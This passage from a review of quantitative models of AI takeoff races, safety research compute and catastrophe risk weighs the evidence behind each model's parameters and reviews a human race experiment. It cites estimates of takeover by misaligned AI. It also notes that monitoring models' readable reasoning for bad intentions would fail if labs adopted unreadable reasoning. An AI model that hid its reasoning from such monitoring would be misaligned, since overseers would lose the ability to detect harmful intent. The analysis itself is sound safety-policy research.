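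Delay reduces hazard less in a short takeoff, which packs the same danger into fewer months. With an 18-month takeoff and a 50 percent research share, a month's delay removes 10.8 percent of hazard through extra safety knowledge and adds 2.6 percent through longer exposure. With a 9-month takeoff the figures are 11.0 and 6.4 percent, so the net reduction is little more than half as large. In that shorter takeoff, if its rivals kept research at 50 percent, a lab would do better either to slow down almost completely or to race as fast as it could.

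Gan also holds the strength of competition at its 18-month value and lets the labs choose:

| Full-speed takeoff | Fitted safety yield | Compute that racing labs put into research | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.091 | 95 percent | 77 percent | 9.8 percent |
| 12 months | 0.089 | 95 percent | 79 percent | 7.9 percent |
| 18 months | 0.086 | 50 percent | 75 percent | 5.8 percent |
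| 24 months | 0.085 | 37 percent | 70 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 36 months | 0.084 | 33 percent | 66 percent | 3.8 percent |

The yield hardly changes, and the common rule remains far safer than the race at every length, but the speed of the race changes a lot. This uncertainty matters because the forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model, as Gan reports them, have medians between 9 and 18 months and 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years.

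The split between state risk and step risk also has little effect on the yield. Refitting the equation with state risk at a quarter or three quarters of the total, instead of half, gives a yield of 0.085 or 0.088. But as state risk's share grows, labs can avoid more of the total risk by moving faster, which is why the calibration eventually fails.

Estimates of the overall risk differ widely too. Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and medians in surveys of AI researchers range from 5 to 10 percent. A lower risk does not change the yield as long as the assessment regime still cuts the hazard by the same proportion.

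Gan's result about the race is more sensitive to the risk estimate. If the full-speed risk is 10 percent, a month's delay at his racing speed removes only 0.63 percent of hazard, measured as in the figures above. Labs refuse any delay that removes less than 0.75 percent, even with no prize for arriving first. So at the risk levels surveyed researchers report, labs would race faster than Gan assumes even without a contest for leadership, and his finding that the prize drives most of the race would not hold. Gan notes that his risk figure is for a full-speed takeoff, so it should be higher than a general forecast, which has to allow for slower takeoffs or none.

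### How much research goes into safety

Evidence on compute is better than evidence on what safety research achieves. Gan cites a finding that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about as fast between mid-2025 and mid-2026, though Gan calls this a fast case. Neither figure exactly measures a leading lab's total compute, which is the quantity in the model.

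Gan assumes that 5 percent of all compute goes to safety. He also cites an Anthropic figure of about 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026, which is about 3.3 percent of all compute if safety and other research together take 55 percent, as in his scenario. Under his learning rule, a lab that devotes 3.3 percent to safety learns only about 9 percent more slowly than one that devotes 5 percent, so an error of this size in the safety share would matter much less than an error in the yield.

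One week at one company is weak evidence about the industry, and the figure depends on what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. In its projections, it assumes that a lab devoting 25 percent of its compute to safety gains as much capability from this as it would from using another 5 percent directly for capability. Gan uses the same ratio, one fifth, in his cases where safety research advances capability, but neither he nor the AI Futures Project has measured it.

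*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, looks at companies' publications, which are easier for an outsider to count than compute. But a lab that publishes its safety findings and keeps its capability findings secret will look more devoted to safety than it is.

The effect of extra safety compute is another assumption. The 17-month figure in the table above depends on Gan's rule that half of the usual learning grows with the square root of the safety share. If that half grew only with the fourth root, a lab with all its compute in safety research would need about 30 months, the whole time the regulator allows. If it grew with the three-quarters power of the share, 9 months would be enough. An experiment that gave similar safety teams different amounts of compute could narrow this range, but it would also need to measure how much protection their findings provided.

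### Evidence for the growth models

The growth models have one reasonably well-measured parameter, the curvature of utility, γ. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft cites studies of asset prices, labour supply and people's willingness to shift consumption between years, and most of them point to a γ above 1, which the wealth effect requires. However, these studies observe fairly small changes in people's own consumption, while the model applies γ to societies many times richer than today's and to everyone's survival.

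The exact value of γ moderately affects how quickly the hazard falls. With Aschenbrenner's values for danger and protection, and with feasible long-run growth and population growth both at 1 percent a year, the hazard eventually halves every 1,040 years if γ is 1.2, every 620 years if it is 1.5, and every 420 years if it is 3.

The evidence is much weaker for ε, which measures how strongly consumption adds to danger, and β, which measures how strongly safety goods reduce it. Aschenbrenner infers that ε is larger than β from the rise in danger over the past century. His evidence for that rise includes the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of how close humanity is to catastrophe. He found no good data on safety spending.

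Even if the argument is right, it gives only the sign of ε − β. Suppose output grew twentyfold and the fraction spent on safety stayed the same. Then ε − β is 0.23 if the hazard doubled and 0.77 if it rose tenfold.

That difference can decide whether civilisation has any chance of lasting. In the model, a society can contain the danger only if (ε − β) ÷ β is below q, which measures how fast research can improve safety goods relative to population growth. With β at 0.3, that ratio is 0.8 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. Aschenbrenner cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for q from Jones and Romer (2010). The outcome in the first case depends on where q lies in that range, while in the second catastrophe is certain for any q within it.

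He also cites a 2017 paper by Bloom and colleagues that found sharply diminishing returns to research in many sectors, which suggests a q near the bottom of the range. If q is 0.5, his illustrative ε of 0.4 and β of 0.3 are safe, but raising ε to 0.45 reaches the point where society can no longer bring the danger down. This evidence all concerns research in general, and he assumes safety research has the same returns because he sees no reason to think otherwise.

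Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible" but sets it aside, partly because he thinks the other case is more likely and partly because no intervention could help if catastrophe were certain. The second reason is a sensible basis for choosing what to work on, but it isn't evidence that the danger is containable. The rise and fall in his simulation therefore depends on his assumption that it is.

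The simulation's starting hazard of 0.1 percent a year is a common benchmark in the literature, not a measurement. If the planner behaved the same way, halving the hazard at every date would raise the chance of surviving indefinitely from 19 percent to 44 percent, and doubling it would lower the chance to 4 percent.

### Does safety knowledge fade?

Gan assumes rather than estimates the rate at which safety knowledge loses its value. The assumption matters even at full speed. In his test cases, the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 87 percent if half of the knowledge from the start of the takeoff has faded by the end and the underlying danger is the same.

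The AI Futures Project's post suggests one way safety knowledge could lose value. Some models reason in text before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs of bad intentions. The AI Futures Project wants regulation to reward companies that keep this reasoning readable, because unreadable reasoning may be cheaper. If a lab switched to a design whose reasoning people couldn't follow, its methods for monitoring the text would become mostly useless at once, even if it had developed them recently.

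This loss depends on a design choice, whereas the two kinds of decay in the equations reduce knowledge steadily with time or with progress. A rule about designs could therefore prevent the loss. It would also make the stock of safety knowledge depend partly on the race, because a lab under pressure to move fast has more reason to choose the cheaper design.

Researchers could measure decay by applying the same safety method to successive models and recording how much harmful behaviour it still catches. This would show whether the method works on stronger models, but not how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

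### How people behave in a race

The race models also make assumptions about how competitors respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested these responses with 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

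A player who won or tied risked a setback. The risk grew with the player's own fraction of unsafe choices, and its maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those with a maximum of 60 percent, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis that followed these results.

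The clearest exploratory finding is that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Race position had a weaker effect. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048) in the analysis that adjusted for the player's first choice. Without that adjustment, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

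The estimates also imply that the effect disappears, and may reverse, when a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the title, especially since players' positions were not assigned at random and unsafe choices moved players ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han also fit an evolutionary model in which strategies with higher payoffs are more likely to spread. It reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups, but it fits best when payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread.

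The experiment provides little evidence about how labs would use safety knowledge. Players could not do safety research, and an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas in the AI race models a catastrophe at one lab harms every lab. Every player also had a rival, so we cannot tell from the results how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition.
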